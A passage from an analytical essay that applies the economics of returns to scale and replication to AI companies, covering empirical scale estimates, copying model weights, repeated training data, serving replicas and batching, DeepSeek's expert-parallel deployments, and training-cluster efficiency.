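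Later work on American data gives similar results. Ahmad, Fernald and Khan (2019), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux*, again estimate constant or slightly decreasing returns, using two sets of industry data that cover 30 years. They check their estimates against an identity:

r = (price ÷ cost of the last unit) × (1 − profit as a share of revenue)

Their estimates imply that prices are about 12% above the cost of the last unit. Other recent studies put the margin at 15% to 40%. If r is 1, a 12% margin implies profits of about 11% of revenue. A 40% margin with the same profits would require an r of 1.25, and the authors find no sign of returns that high. Lubik (2016), in *How Large Are Returns to Scale in the U.S.?*, fits a model of the whole economy and finds returns that are at most slightly increasing and statistically indistinguishable from constant.

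Records of individual firms avoid the problem of adding unlike industries together. Chan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable vs. Productive Technologies*, use 4.3 million annual records of Canadian companies from 2001 to 2019. Their average estimate of r is 0.97, at which doubling every input multiplies output by 1.96. Estimates for the largest 5% of firms are 0.10 higher than for the smaller half, or 0.08 higher within the same industry. Most of the variation comes from lasting differences between firms, rather than from good and bad years at the same firm.

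These estimates assume that each firm maximises profit and takes the prices of its output and materials as given. Then, if a firm spends 50% of its revenue on materials, using 1% more materials must raise output by 0.5%. The higher estimated returns of large firms come entirely from this step, since larger firms tend to spend a larger share of their revenue on materials. The assumption about prices fails when a firm has some power over what it charges. Such a firm has to charge less to sell more, so its revenue grows more slowly than its output, and a method based on revenue understates r. *Using Firm Optimization to Evaluate and Estimate Returns to Scale* draws the same distinction between revenue and production, and its abstract recommends checking any estimate against profits.

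### What the estimates cannot settle

An average of 0.97 is consistent with the replication argument, because firms seldom copy everything and the inputs that records count as identical often differ in quality. Suppose that a firm has constant returns, with labour and capital contributing equally. It doubles its capital and its hours of work, but it runs out of equally good applicants, so the new employees are only 90% as productive as the old. Its effective labour grows by a factor of 1.9, so its output grows by a factor of √(1.9 × 2), or about 1.95. An economist who counts hours would estimate r at 0.96, close to the Canadian average, even though the firm has constant returns.

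The error can also go the other way. In a boom, a factory may produce 10% more with only 5% more recorded input, because its staff work harder and its machines run longer each day. r then appears to be 2. *Why Is Productivity Procyclical?* (Basu and Fernald, 2000) lists this varying use of inputs among the main explanations for why productivity rises in booms, alongside increasing returns and shifts of resources between industries.

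Smith (1955), in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale*, points out that comparisons between large and small plants mix old plants with new ones and usually assume that every plant is running at its best output. The plants may also make different products. In a survey of 14 American tyre makers, the four largest spent 65 cents more per tyre on selling and administration than the other ten. They may have been less efficient, or their advertising may have made their tyres, in effect, a different product. Smith describes another method, in which engineers work out the inputs that each step of production needs at different sizes and add up the steps. This avoids mixing old and new plants, but engineers can only include the inputs they know about.

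Using these estimates to judge the replication argument is also somewhat circular. In *Returns to scale in U.S. production*, Basu and Fernald mention the possibility of replication when they discuss why their lowest estimates look implausible. If economists distrust low estimates partly because firms could copy themselves, the remaining estimates are not independent evidence that firms can.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

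Intel and Mail Boxes Etc. both had detailed written instructions, but neither could say exactly which parts made the original work. An engineer would have had little reason to record the length of the cooling hose before it caused trouble. Copying everything avoids this problem because the copy includes the features that matter, even if nobody has identified them.

Pipes are easier to copy than people's experience. Intel could give employees at a new factory the same documents and training, and it had engineers from both sites inspect both lines, but it couldn't duplicate the experience of the people who had built the original. It also had to overcome employees' wish to improve things. McDonald notes that companies reward engineers for making changes and schools treat copying as cheating.

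A computer can copy a file bit for bit without anyone understanding its contents, so a second set of instances starts with everything the first set learned in training, including whatever no one could have written down. Comparing the files would also catch an error like Intel's mistyped setting at once. The physical parts of an AI operation can't be copied this way, so technicians at a second data centre have to learn for themselves whatever the first centre's staff know about keeping it running but never recorded.

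## Copying the files: weights, software and stored data

### Romer's inequality

The replication inequality, f(nx) ≥ n f(x), multiplies every input. But a company that opens a second data centre does not train a second model to run in it. Romer rewrote the argument in 1990 for processes that use designs or files. Let R stand for the rival inputs, such as chips, power and staff, and N for the nonrival ones, such as weights and code. For every whole number λ above 1,

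F(λR, λN) > F(λR, N) = λF(R, N)

The right-hand side is the replication argument. The second process needs its own R but can use the same N, so doubling R alone gives F(2R, N) = 2F(R, N). On the left-hand side, more N would raise output further, provided the extra N is useful. In Jones's example of a new antibiotic, a second laboratory needs its own chemists, equipment and rare ingredients, but it follows the same instructions as the first and makes as many doses.

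Romer's equals sign is a simplification, since replication gives only a lower bound on output. The argument also depends on the premise that anyone who recreates all the relevant conditions will get the same result. Romer concedes that this is partly "a statement of faith" and partly a definition of which conditions are relevant. Hidden inputs are therefore a problem for his version, as they are for the original, but only if they are rival.

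Suppose that 1,000 chips, with the power and staff to run them, complete 10,000 tasks an hour. The company has already trained the weights, so it can copy the same file to a second centre with another 1,000 chips, and the power and staff to run them, and complete 20,000 tasks an hour. The operation has constant returns in chips, power and other rival inputs. Because output doubles without any change in the weights, it rises more than in proportion to all inputs, including files.

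A second copy of the same file does not increase N, because an operation with two identical sets of weights on its disks can do only what it could do with one. Increasing N requires better weights or code that does something new.

Copied software can fail if it relies on details specific to the original site, such as the address of a database or a list of approved machines. It may also require a licence fee for each machine, which raises the cost of the second centre without making it less productive.

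### The file and the loaded copy

Romer's example of a design stored on something physical is a drawing of a turbine blade. General Electric may have spent millions of dollars on engineering to produce the first drawing, but it can make more copies on a photocopier.

Weights on a disk are like the drawing. But to run the model, the chips have to read the weights repeatedly as they produce tokens (words or pieces of words), so the weights must sit in fast memory attached to the chips. That memory is expensive and rival.

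A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a terabyte of memory, and every serving replica needs its own terabyte. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model of this size from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's guide to running it, *Kimi K2 Instruct*, gives a minimum of 16 GPUs of a common type at one byte per parameter. Storing the parameters less precisely makes the loaded copy smaller. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of 8 GPUs for a later version that uses half a byte for most parameters, although those GPUs also have more memory each.

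*Day 0 Kimi-K3 Inference Deployment*, published by the chip maker AMD (2026), gives more detailed figures for the larger Kimi K3. The model has 2.78 trillion parameters, stored in a 1.56-terabyte file. Spread over eight GPUs, it takes up 205 gigabytes on each, or 1.64 terabytes in total. The total is larger than the file because every GPU needs its own copy of some parts. The model uses less than 4% of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens need different parameters, so all of them have to stay loaded. On these figures, a company running 100 serving replicas would use the same file to fill 164 terabytes of memory on 800 GPUs.

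The cost of this memory does not contradict Romer's equation, because the memory comes with the chips and belongs in R.

Within one replica, many instances can share the loaded weights. Romer mentions club goods, which are nonrival only up to a point. A swimming pool, for example, can easily take a second swimmer but eventually gets crowded. AMD's sample settings let up to 64 requests run at once on one loaded copy of Kimi K3. Each request also needs its own memory, about 15 gigabytes on each of the eight GPUs for a context of a million tokens. A second instance therefore takes much less additional memory than the first, until the replica is full and the next instance needs another 1.64 terabytes of weights.

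### Twice the chips and the same text

A finished model can serve customers without its training data. The data matters when a company copies the part of its operation that makes new models. A second copy of the dataset takes up disk space but adds no new information for training the next model.

A company that copies its crawler, a program that collects web pages by following links, can divide the web between the two copies and finish in half the time. This helps if the company is waiting for data, but once the crawlers have covered everything, another pass brings back mostly the same pages, plus whatever people have written since. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for training grows fourfold. Text is therefore close to a fixed factor for a company that trains on the web.

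If such a company doubled its training chips and used the second half to repeat the original training run exactly, it would only get the same model again. It would do better to train a larger model, go through the text more times, or train several different models on the text and combine them.

Researchers have tested both, usually by measuring *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model made four passes, or *epochs*, through 44 billion tokens of training data, while another of the same size made a single pass through 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher, although it had seen a quarter as much distinct text.

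They fitted a formula in which j extra passes make a dataset worth as much as

1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−j/15))

datasets of the same size, all fresh and each used once. The formula gives these values:

| Passes | Worth in fresh datasets | Effect of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.97 | × 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | × 1.89 |
| 8 | 6.59 | × 1.77 |
| 16 | 10.48 | × 1.59 |
| 32 | 14.10 | × 1.35 |
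| 64 | 15.78 | × 1.12 |

A company that has trained on its text once can double its training by repeating the text, and gain almost as much as it would from new text. After 32 passes, another doubling is equivalent to only 12% more data, and no number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16 fresh datasets of the same size.

### When repetition does harm

The 2023 formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition because under it an extra pass can never make a model worse. In practice models *overfit*, meaning they learn the peculiarities of their training text and become worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs but left it out of the formula because they expected that better training settings could prevent it.

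Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

k × j × m / u

where k is a constant, j is the number of extra passes, m is the number of parameters and u is the number of distinct tokens. Larger models suffer more from repetition, and more distinct text protects them. In the version that fits best, each extra pass also does more damage than the one before.

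They then tested the formulas by training the models each one specified. With 500 million distinct tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, the 2023 formula specified 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while theirs specified 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) of 17.7, and the smaller one had 19.3. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old results, because a formula with more constants can nearly always fit those better.

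Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. With 5 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth nothing or less after eight passes. With 300, they were still worth about 0.65 of a fresh token.

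The way text repeats also matters. Loss rose sharply when Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole collection before repeating any of it. Merging two crawls could also repeat text unevenly. The same press release or licence text may appear on hundreds of sites, and a merger that didn't remove duplicates would add hundreds more copies. If every page instead appeared exactly twice, the result would be much like a second pass through the collection.

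Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of repetition in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* by drawing 90% of the training tokens from documents that appeared once and 10% from a small pool of documents that appeared many times. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, which was about 155 for their largest model, with 344 million parameters. Loss in the worst cases rose by only 1% to 4%. But loss falls so slowly as computing power increases that the largest model did no better than one trained on text without repeats using 67% of the computing power. The researchers treat that figure as approximate because the conversion rests on only six training runs without repeats. A company that doubles its crawlers may therefore need to put more work into removing duplicates to avoid being worse off.

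### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could become with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of text. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually made the models worse. They fixed this with much stronger *weight decay*, a setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, models kept improving as they got larger. Lovelace and colleagues likewise found that strong weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

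Kim and colleagues' other method comes closer to replication. They trained several models on the same text, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. This worked better than training one very large model. They estimate that, with no limit on the number or size of the models, this method would match what the ordinary method could do with 5.17 times as much text. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each already did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much.

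Copying a training operation can be worthwhile even if the text stays the same, as long as the copies start differently. But with text as the fixed factor, adding models has diminishing marginal returns. Loss fell towards a floor as the number of models grew, and each doubling removed only about half of the remaining distance.

Developers already use some of these methods. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports training two models with four passes through about 570 billion tokens, on the grounds that repeating good text can work better than one pass through more text of lower quality. Moonshot rephrased some of Kimi K2's training text. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that the model could then be trained on the same fact several times without repeating the same sentence. Rephrasing may help a model learn a fact, but it does not add new facts.

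The experiments with repeated text are small by commercial standards. Kim and colleagues mostly used 200 million tokens, while Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion, which is 77,500 times as many. The number of useful passes could be quite different for a large model, and better settings may raise it. I put more weight on the pattern that recurs across the studies, in which the first repeat is nearly as good as new text and later ones are worth less and less.

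### Data that grows with the operation

The best number of passes over the training text changes less with model size when the supply of text grows along with the model. When Chai and Xiong gave models of different sizes the same billion distinct tokens, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave each model text in proportion to its size, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web pages, for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On computer code it fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5.

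The distinction between scale and proportion also applies here. In their measurements, the harm from repetition depends on j × m / u, which also appears in the simple penalty. Doubling the parameters alone doubles this ratio, while doubling both parameters and distinct text leaves it unchanged. Repetition therefore harms a larger model more only if its distinct text has not grown in proportion to its parameters.

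Some data grows in proportion when a company copies its operation. If a second centre serves new users, it collects questions, corrections and complaints that the first centre does not have. A camera in a second warehouse records events that the first warehouse's camera could not. In both cases the company has doubled the source of the data as well as the equipment that records it, whereas a second camera pointed at the same shelf would double only the equipment.

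When a company adds users, their logs usually contain some new problems and some that earlier users already had. Suppose one group of users brings 500,000 distinct problems to a coding assistant, and a second group brings another 500,000, of which 300,000 also appeared in the first group. The company now has twice as many records but only 700,000 distinct problems, or 1.4 times as many. The repeated problems still help it learn which problems are common. But for teaching a model to solve new problems, the company should count distinct problems, because counting records or machines would suggest that its data had doubled.

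### Copies that change after copying

Weights and code are easy to share partly because an operation normally reads them without altering them. It does alter other files, such as customer records, lists of unfinished tasks and notes that instances keep for later. A copy of these files is accurate only at the moment of copying. If two centres start the day with the same task list and do not coordinate, both will do the same work. If a customer changes their address at one centre, the other will keep using the old address.

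The weights can also diverge if each centre keeps training its model on its own work. Suppose two centres start with the same file, then one trains its model on tax returns for a month while the other trains on repairs to accounting software. Each model may improve at its own work, but neither will have learned everything the other has. Copying either file can't produce a single model with both sets of skills.

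The operator could send the records from both centres to one place and train a single model on all of them, which takes chips and time. It could also run both models on every task and combine their predictions, but it would pay to run two models for each answer. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid that expense through *distillation*. They trained a new model from scratch on a mix of the original training data and text generated by eight combined models. The new model was one-eighth of their combined size and kept 83% of their advantage over the best single model of its size.

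Those eight models had all learned from the same text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about copies with different experience. Such copies have more distinct knowledge to combine, but if only one model in eight has learned a fact, the other seven may outweigh it in the average.

A company can avoid the problem by updating all its copies together, much as Intel kept its production lines alike. It can keep the weights fixed at every centre between updates, collect records from all of them, train one update and send the same file to each. Every centre then benefits, after a delay, from what happened at the others.

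Training the update uses rival inputs. Twice as many centres produce about twice as many records, so the company needs about twice as many training chips to process them all in the same time. If it doubles only the chips that serve customers, it must ignore half of the new records or update its model half as often.

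## Copying the hardware: serving replicas and training runs

An AI company needs hardware to run its finished models and to train new ones. If it doubles the hardware that runs a model, it can answer about twice as many requests. If it doubles its training hardware and repeats its last run on the new half, it only reproduces a model it already has. To train a better model, it has to connect the chips into a single larger machine. In Lipsey's terms, that is reconfiguration, which the replication argument does not cover.

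### Why a replica has a minimum efficient scale

A serving replica handles each request in two stages. During *prefill*, it can process all the tokens in the user's prompt at once. During *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

At every decoding step, the chips read the model's weights from memory and calculate with them. *Batching* lets the chips use one reading for many requests. If 50 users are each waiting for their next token, the chips can read each weight once and use it 50 times.

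Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how large a batch should be. In the simplest case, the model fits on one chip, uses all its parameters for every token and gets only short prompts. Then

time per step = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes each one takes up, B is how many bytes the chip can read per second, b is the number of requests in the batch, and C is how many operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time for reading and the second is the time for arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

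Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip reads 4 terabytes and does 2,000 trillion operations per second.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 12.5 ms |
| 50 | 12.5 ms | 4,000 | 0.25 ms |
| 250 | 12.5 ms | 20,000 | 0.05 ms |
| 500 | 25 ms | 20,000 | 0.05 ms |

Each additional request up to 250 adds no cost and delays nobody, so the replica reaches its minimum efficient scale at 250 requests. Beyond that, the chip produces no more tokens per second and every user waits longer, so Erdil recommends sending further requests to another replica. The best batch size, pC/(2B), depends on the chip and on how precisely the company stores the weights, but not on the number of parameters.

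A comparison of two chips fits the formula. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports how fast a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek runs when serving one request at a time. NVIDIA's B300 has about 46 times the arithmetic power of its older H20 at the precisions used, but reads memory only 1.67 times as fast. The highest speeds were 384 tokens per second on B300s and 271 on H20s, a ratio of 1.42. Nearly all of the B300's additional arithmetic power therefore does nothing to increase speed with a batch of one.

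A replica can batch only as many requests as fit in the memory left after loading the weights. NVIDIA gives figures for DeepSeek's R1 model on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Weights and intermediate results take up about 80 gigabytes on each GPU and leave 100 gigabytes free. A request with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000 needs about 0.2 gigabytes, so each GPU can hold 500 requests and the server 4,000.

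Measured gains from batching are smaller than the formula's, but they level off in the same way. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports that raising the number of simultaneous requests from 2 to 384 multiplied throughput by 19, but doubling it to 768 added only 4%. The gains are smaller partly because the chips have to read each request's context as well as the shared weights. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, so the chips have to read more of the weights for a bigger batch.

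### DeepSeek's smallest units

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the parameters belong to *experts*, blocks of weights that specialise during training. Each layer with experts has 256 and sends each token to 8 of them, so an average expert receives one token in 32. For every expert to get a batch of 250 tokens, the replica would need 8,000 requests at once. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a version of DeepSeek's overview of its system, gives this need for many simultaneous requests as the reason for spreading one replica over many servers.

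The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes separate units for prefill and decode. The smallest prefill unit has 32 GPUs, and the smallest decode unit has 320. In the decode unit, each GPU holds one expert per layer, and 64 of them hold either a copy of a busy expert or the expert that every token uses. A complete operation needs one unit of each kind, or at least 352 GPUs.

DeepSeek later reduced the decode unit to 144 GPUs, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Other operators have used even smaller units. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes serving R1, which has the same architecture as V3, on H20s. The 2026 LMSYS report does the same for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

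| Model | Year | GPU | GPUs in a prefill unit | GPUs in a high-throughput decode unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | H800 | 32 | 320 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 2025 | H800 | 32 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | H20 | 8 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | H20 | 16 or 32 | 16 or 32 |

V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, yet its smallest decode unit has a twentieth as many GPUs. The choice of chip explains part of the difference in GPU count. In Erdil's formula, the best batch size is proportional to a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory speed. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that this ratio is an eighth as high for the H20 as for the H100, a close relative of the H800. An H20 therefore needs only about an eighth of the batch size to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even so, the paper calculates that 16 H20s decoding 64 requests would spend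 longer on memory traffic than on arithmetic.

If a replica only had to hold the model's weights, it could be much smaller. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* points out that R1's weights fit on two B300s. Two B300s can run the model, but whether they run it cheaply depends on how many requests fit in the remaining memory.

### One large replica or two small ones

A company with 32 H20s can run V4-Pro on one replica of 32 GPUs or two of 16. LMSYS tested both sizes. With 16 or 32 requests per GPU, the smaller replicas produced 3.6% to 20% more tokens per GPU, because more of the traffic between experts stayed within a server, where the links are fastest. The advantage did not hold at every number of requests.

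The larger replica is better for very long requests. It spreads one set of experts over all 32 GPUs, while two smaller replicas each need their own set, so it has more memory left for requests. At a context of a million tokens, it holds four requests per GPU (128 in total), compared with two per GPU (64 in total) for the two smaller replicas.

Connecting servers has the same advantage when a company arranges its GPUs for speed. A single server with eight GPUs can hold only one request of a million tokens, so two separate servers can hold two, but connecting them raises the total to four. The connected pair is slower, generating 150 to 174 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 183 to 271 for one server on its own.

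Two small replicas therefore set the lower limit in the replication inequality, and joining the hardware sometimes does better. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, likewise calculates that each server performs better as more servers join one unit. This is compatible with LMSYS's throughput figures, because the added traffic between servers eventually slows them more than the added room for requests helps.

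Once a company has chosen a replica size, it can add identical replicas and use a *load balancer*, a program that sends each request to a replica with room for it. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek's service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, because DeepSeek added servers by day and released them at night. At eight GPUs per server, the peak was 2,224 GPUs, enough for at most 15 decode units of 144 GPUs each. A company can't add half a unit, just as it can't build one and a half plants, but this problem is already small at that size and would almost disappear with units of 16 GPUs.

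People outside DeepSeek have also copied the design. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a version on 96 H100s that generated 22,300 tokens per second on each server, while DeepSeek's own decode servers averaged about 14,800. These figures don't show that the copy is better, because LMSYS's comes from a test with prompts of fixed length and DeepSeek's from live traffic on different chips. But the copy's builders got a comparable result without DeepSeek's staff or data centre.

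### What the replicas share

Replicas behind a load balancer still share a network, storage and a power feed, so they can slow one another down if the operator doesn't expand these in proportion to the number of replicas.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system that connects 384 AI chips, shows what it takes to expand the network. Its designers report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one, and that the links between servers add less than a microsecond of delay. To achieve this, they used 4 of the system's 16 racks only for switches. These figures describe the capacity of the links and do not measure how much busy replicas slow one another down, but they suggest that a company doubling its servers should plan to double its switches too.

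Storage can grow automatically as machines are added. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a shared pool made from 10% of each machine's ordinary memory. The pool holds intermediate results that a conversation will need again within minutes. Results that stay useful for longer are kept on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours.

Reusing this stored work greatly increases output. In the DeepSeek system that the CloudMatrix384 paper describes, 56.3% of input tokens were already in storage from earlier requests, so each prefill GPU could handle 9,213 tokens a second while processing only 4,026 new ones. Suppose the company opens a second operation with its own storage, and the load balancer picks one of the two at random for each request. If each request can reuse the work of only one earlier request, the share of tokens reused halves to about 28%, and each GPU handles only about 5,600 tokens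 a second. Doubling all the hardware then yields only 1.2 times the prefill output. The company can recover nearly all of the loss by sending each user back to the operation that served them before.

Sharing a load balancer can also raise output per chip. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about 10 (10%) when the average is 100, and by about 100 (1%) when the average is 10,000. A large operation can therefore keep a smaller share of its replicas spare. It still needs spare capacity for the daytime peak, when its users are busy at the same time.

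Power is harder to share when chips are working at full capacity. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that software that keeps a chip's arithmetic, memory and network busy at the same time can push the chip to its power limit, which slows it down. Replicas could slow down in a similar way if they share a power feed that can't supply all of them at full load.

GPUs within one replica depend on one another much more closely than replicas do. The GPUs exchange results at each layer, and all of them wait for the slowest. If one expert gets much more work than the others, the GPU that holds it delays the rest. To reduce these delays, DeepSeek copies the busiest experts onto additional GPUs and updates its choice about every ten minutes. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that a better way of dividing the work raised the throughput of DeepSeek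 V4 by 4.9%. In LMSYS's tests of V4-Pro, placing the experts according to measured traffic added 13.5%. Separate replicas don't wait for one another, so a slow one delays only its own users.

Smaller units also limit how many GPUs a failure can stop. LMSYS gave this as one reason for choosing decode units of 16 GPUs for R1. If one GPU fails and its unit has to stop, the other 15 GPUs stop too, whereas a unit of 320 could lose the other 319.

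### The same model twice

*DeepSeek-V4* describes how closely two models can match if two clusters carry out the same training run. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Many processors on a chip add to the same total, and they may finish in a different order each time. DeepSeek wrote its software to fix the order, which makes training repeatable to the last bit. Engineers can use a repeated run to look for faulty hardware, but customers get nothing from a second, identical model. Without such software, the two models would differ slightly, but there would be no reason to expect either to be better.

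The clusters can't simply do half of the run each, because training steps happen in sequence. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, the chips calculate how to change the weights to improve its predictions, and the next step starts from the changed weights. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, which is about 447,000 successive steps. If two clusters each trained on half of the text, the company would have two models, each trained on only half.

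To train one model on all of the text, the two clusters have to share every step. Each processes half of the batch, then they combine the changes they calculated and apply the same update to their weights before the next step begins. A batch for V4.1-Flash contained only about 1,500 sequences at the start of training, when sequences were about 64,000 tokens long, and about 100 late in the run, when they were a million tokens long. To share such a late step among more than 100 groups of chips, a company has to divide single sequences between groups, which then have to communicate during the step as well as at the end. It could use larger batches instead, but the model would then get fewer updates from the same text.

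### What it costs to join the chips

Chips that train together lose time when they wait for data from one another. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, and communication between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations. GPUs that alternated between the two would have calculated only about half the time. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the GPUs could do both at once. This avoided nearly all of the delay, but each GPU had to use 20 of its 132 processing units (15%) for communication.

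*DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for hiding the communication between experts behind computation. In V4-Pro, sending a token to an expert and back requires one byte of traffic for every 6,144 operations, so communication can stay hidden as long as a chip does at most 6,144 operations in the time its network link takes to carry one byte. With a link of 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of the links between servers in V3's cluster, a chip that can do more than 307 trillion operations per second would have to wait for data.

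This condition does not depend on the number of chips, so a larger cluster need not lose more to this kind of traffic, as long as every link keeps its speed. Links get congested in a badly arranged cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that scattering a job at random across a cluster of 512 GPUs can make it two to three times slower.

Chips also wait when engineers divide a model's layers into stages, like an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last has finished. With s stages and m equal pieces of work, a simple line is idle for this share of the time:

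(s − 1) / (m + s − 1)

With 4 stages and 12 pieces, the idle share is 20%. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 15% to 25% as a rule of thumb for four stages, and puts communication overhead at 10% to 15% for 64 GPUs that divide the weights among them. DeepSeek reduced idle time in V3's training by feeding work into the pipeline from both ends.

Engineers usually report the overall loss as *scaling efficiency*, the actual speedup divided by the speedup they would get if every added chip contributed fully. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) cites an efficiency of about 95% for Intel's Gaudi2 chips when a cluster grew from 256 to 384. The cluster had 1.5 times as many chips and ran about 1.43 times as fast, which corresponds to an r of about 0.87 in the formula that defines returns to scale. If the same rate of loss continued, doubling the chips would multiply speed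 by 1.83. The paper also cites efficiencies above 90% to 95% for well-tuned systems with at least 1,000 GPUs. The r implied by such a figure depends on the size of the smaller cluster in the comparison, and efficiency is likely to be lower in an ordinary training run than in a well-tuned benchmark.

Another measure, *model FLOPs utilization*, is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that goes into the calculations the model needs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on B300s, or 18% including the slow period after each restart. The restarts therefore reduce useful computing by about a seventh. Scale explains only part of the remaining gap between 21% and 100%, since even a single chip falls well short of its maximum.

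Restarts are likely to waste a larger share of time as clusters grow. Suppose hardware faults stop a training run every ten hours and each stop wastes half an hour, or 5% of the time. With twice as many equally reliable chips, a fault stops the run about every five hours. If each stop still wastes half an hour, the run loses 10% of its time on twice as many chips, while two separate runs of the original size would each lose only 5%.

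### Fixed jobs and growing jobs

Two laws from computer science describe what a larger machine can gain. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, applies to a job of fixed size. If a share s of the job's time on one machine goes to work that can't be divided, then n machines finish it faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one cluster, and 5 of those hours of work can't be split across clusters. Ten clusters would take 5 hours for that part and 9.5 hours for the rest, finishing in 14.5 hours, 6.9 times as fast as one cluster. No number of clusters could make the job more than 20 times as fast.

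Gustafson's law, named after the computer scientist John Gustafson, applies to a job that grows with the machine. Here s is the share of time that the larger machine spends on work it can't divide, and the amount of work it does, compared with one machine in the same time, is

s + (1 − s)n

If ten clusters run for 100 hours and spend 5 of those hours on work that can't be divided, they can use the other 95 to do work that would take one cluster 950 hours. In total, they do work that would take one cluster 955 hours, or 9.55 times as much as one cluster does in 100 hours.

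Replication is a case in which the workload grows with the hardware. Ten serving replicas can answer ten times as many questions as one, though they can't answer a single question ten times as fast. Their speedup is slightly better than Gustafson's formula predicts, because each replica answers its own questions, so even the work that can't be divided grows tenfold. Ten replicas that each complete one 100-hour job have done 1,000 hours' worth of work.

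The assembly line illustrates both laws for training. If engineers double the number of stages from 4 to 8 but keep the work at 12 pieces, the idle share rises from 20% to 37%. If they also double the work to 24 pieces, it rises only to 23%. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) kept the work per GPU constant and found that GPUs were about equally busy during the calculating phase whether they worked alone or in groups of 16, 32 or 64. This is consistent with Gustafson's law, though the measurement leaves out the time GPUs spend waiting between calculations.

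Larger models can also make it easier to send data during calculation, so that chips spend less time waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) studies a method in which groups of chips train separately for many steps before they combine their changes. Doubling both sides of a square matrix of weights multiplies the calculations by eight but the data to send by only four. This gives the groups more calculation time in which to send each piece of data, so in the paper's simulations larger models could use slower links. Between exchanges, the method resembles replication, but the groups still have to combine their work into one model.

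Companies usually train larger models when they get larger clusters, so Gustafson's law better predicts how busy their chips will be. But if the chips stay busy, that only means twice as many chips do about twice as many calculations. The company still gets one model, and how much better it is depends on how much it can learn from the additional calculations, which depends partly on how much new text is available.

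Some parts of a training programme fit the replication argument. A company testing many settings on small models can run twice as many tests on two clusters as on one. In reinforcement learning, instances of the model attempt tasks, and a separate group of chips, the trainer, updates the weights according to the results. The instances run on serving replicas, so twice as many replicas can make twice as many attempts an hour. The Beam report notes that the speed of this training depends partly on the supply of finished attempts. Adding replicas speeds it up while the trainer is waiting for attempts. Once the replicas produce attempts faster than the trainer can use them, the company has to enlarge the trainer to speed up training further, and the trainer's chips must work together on one set of weights.

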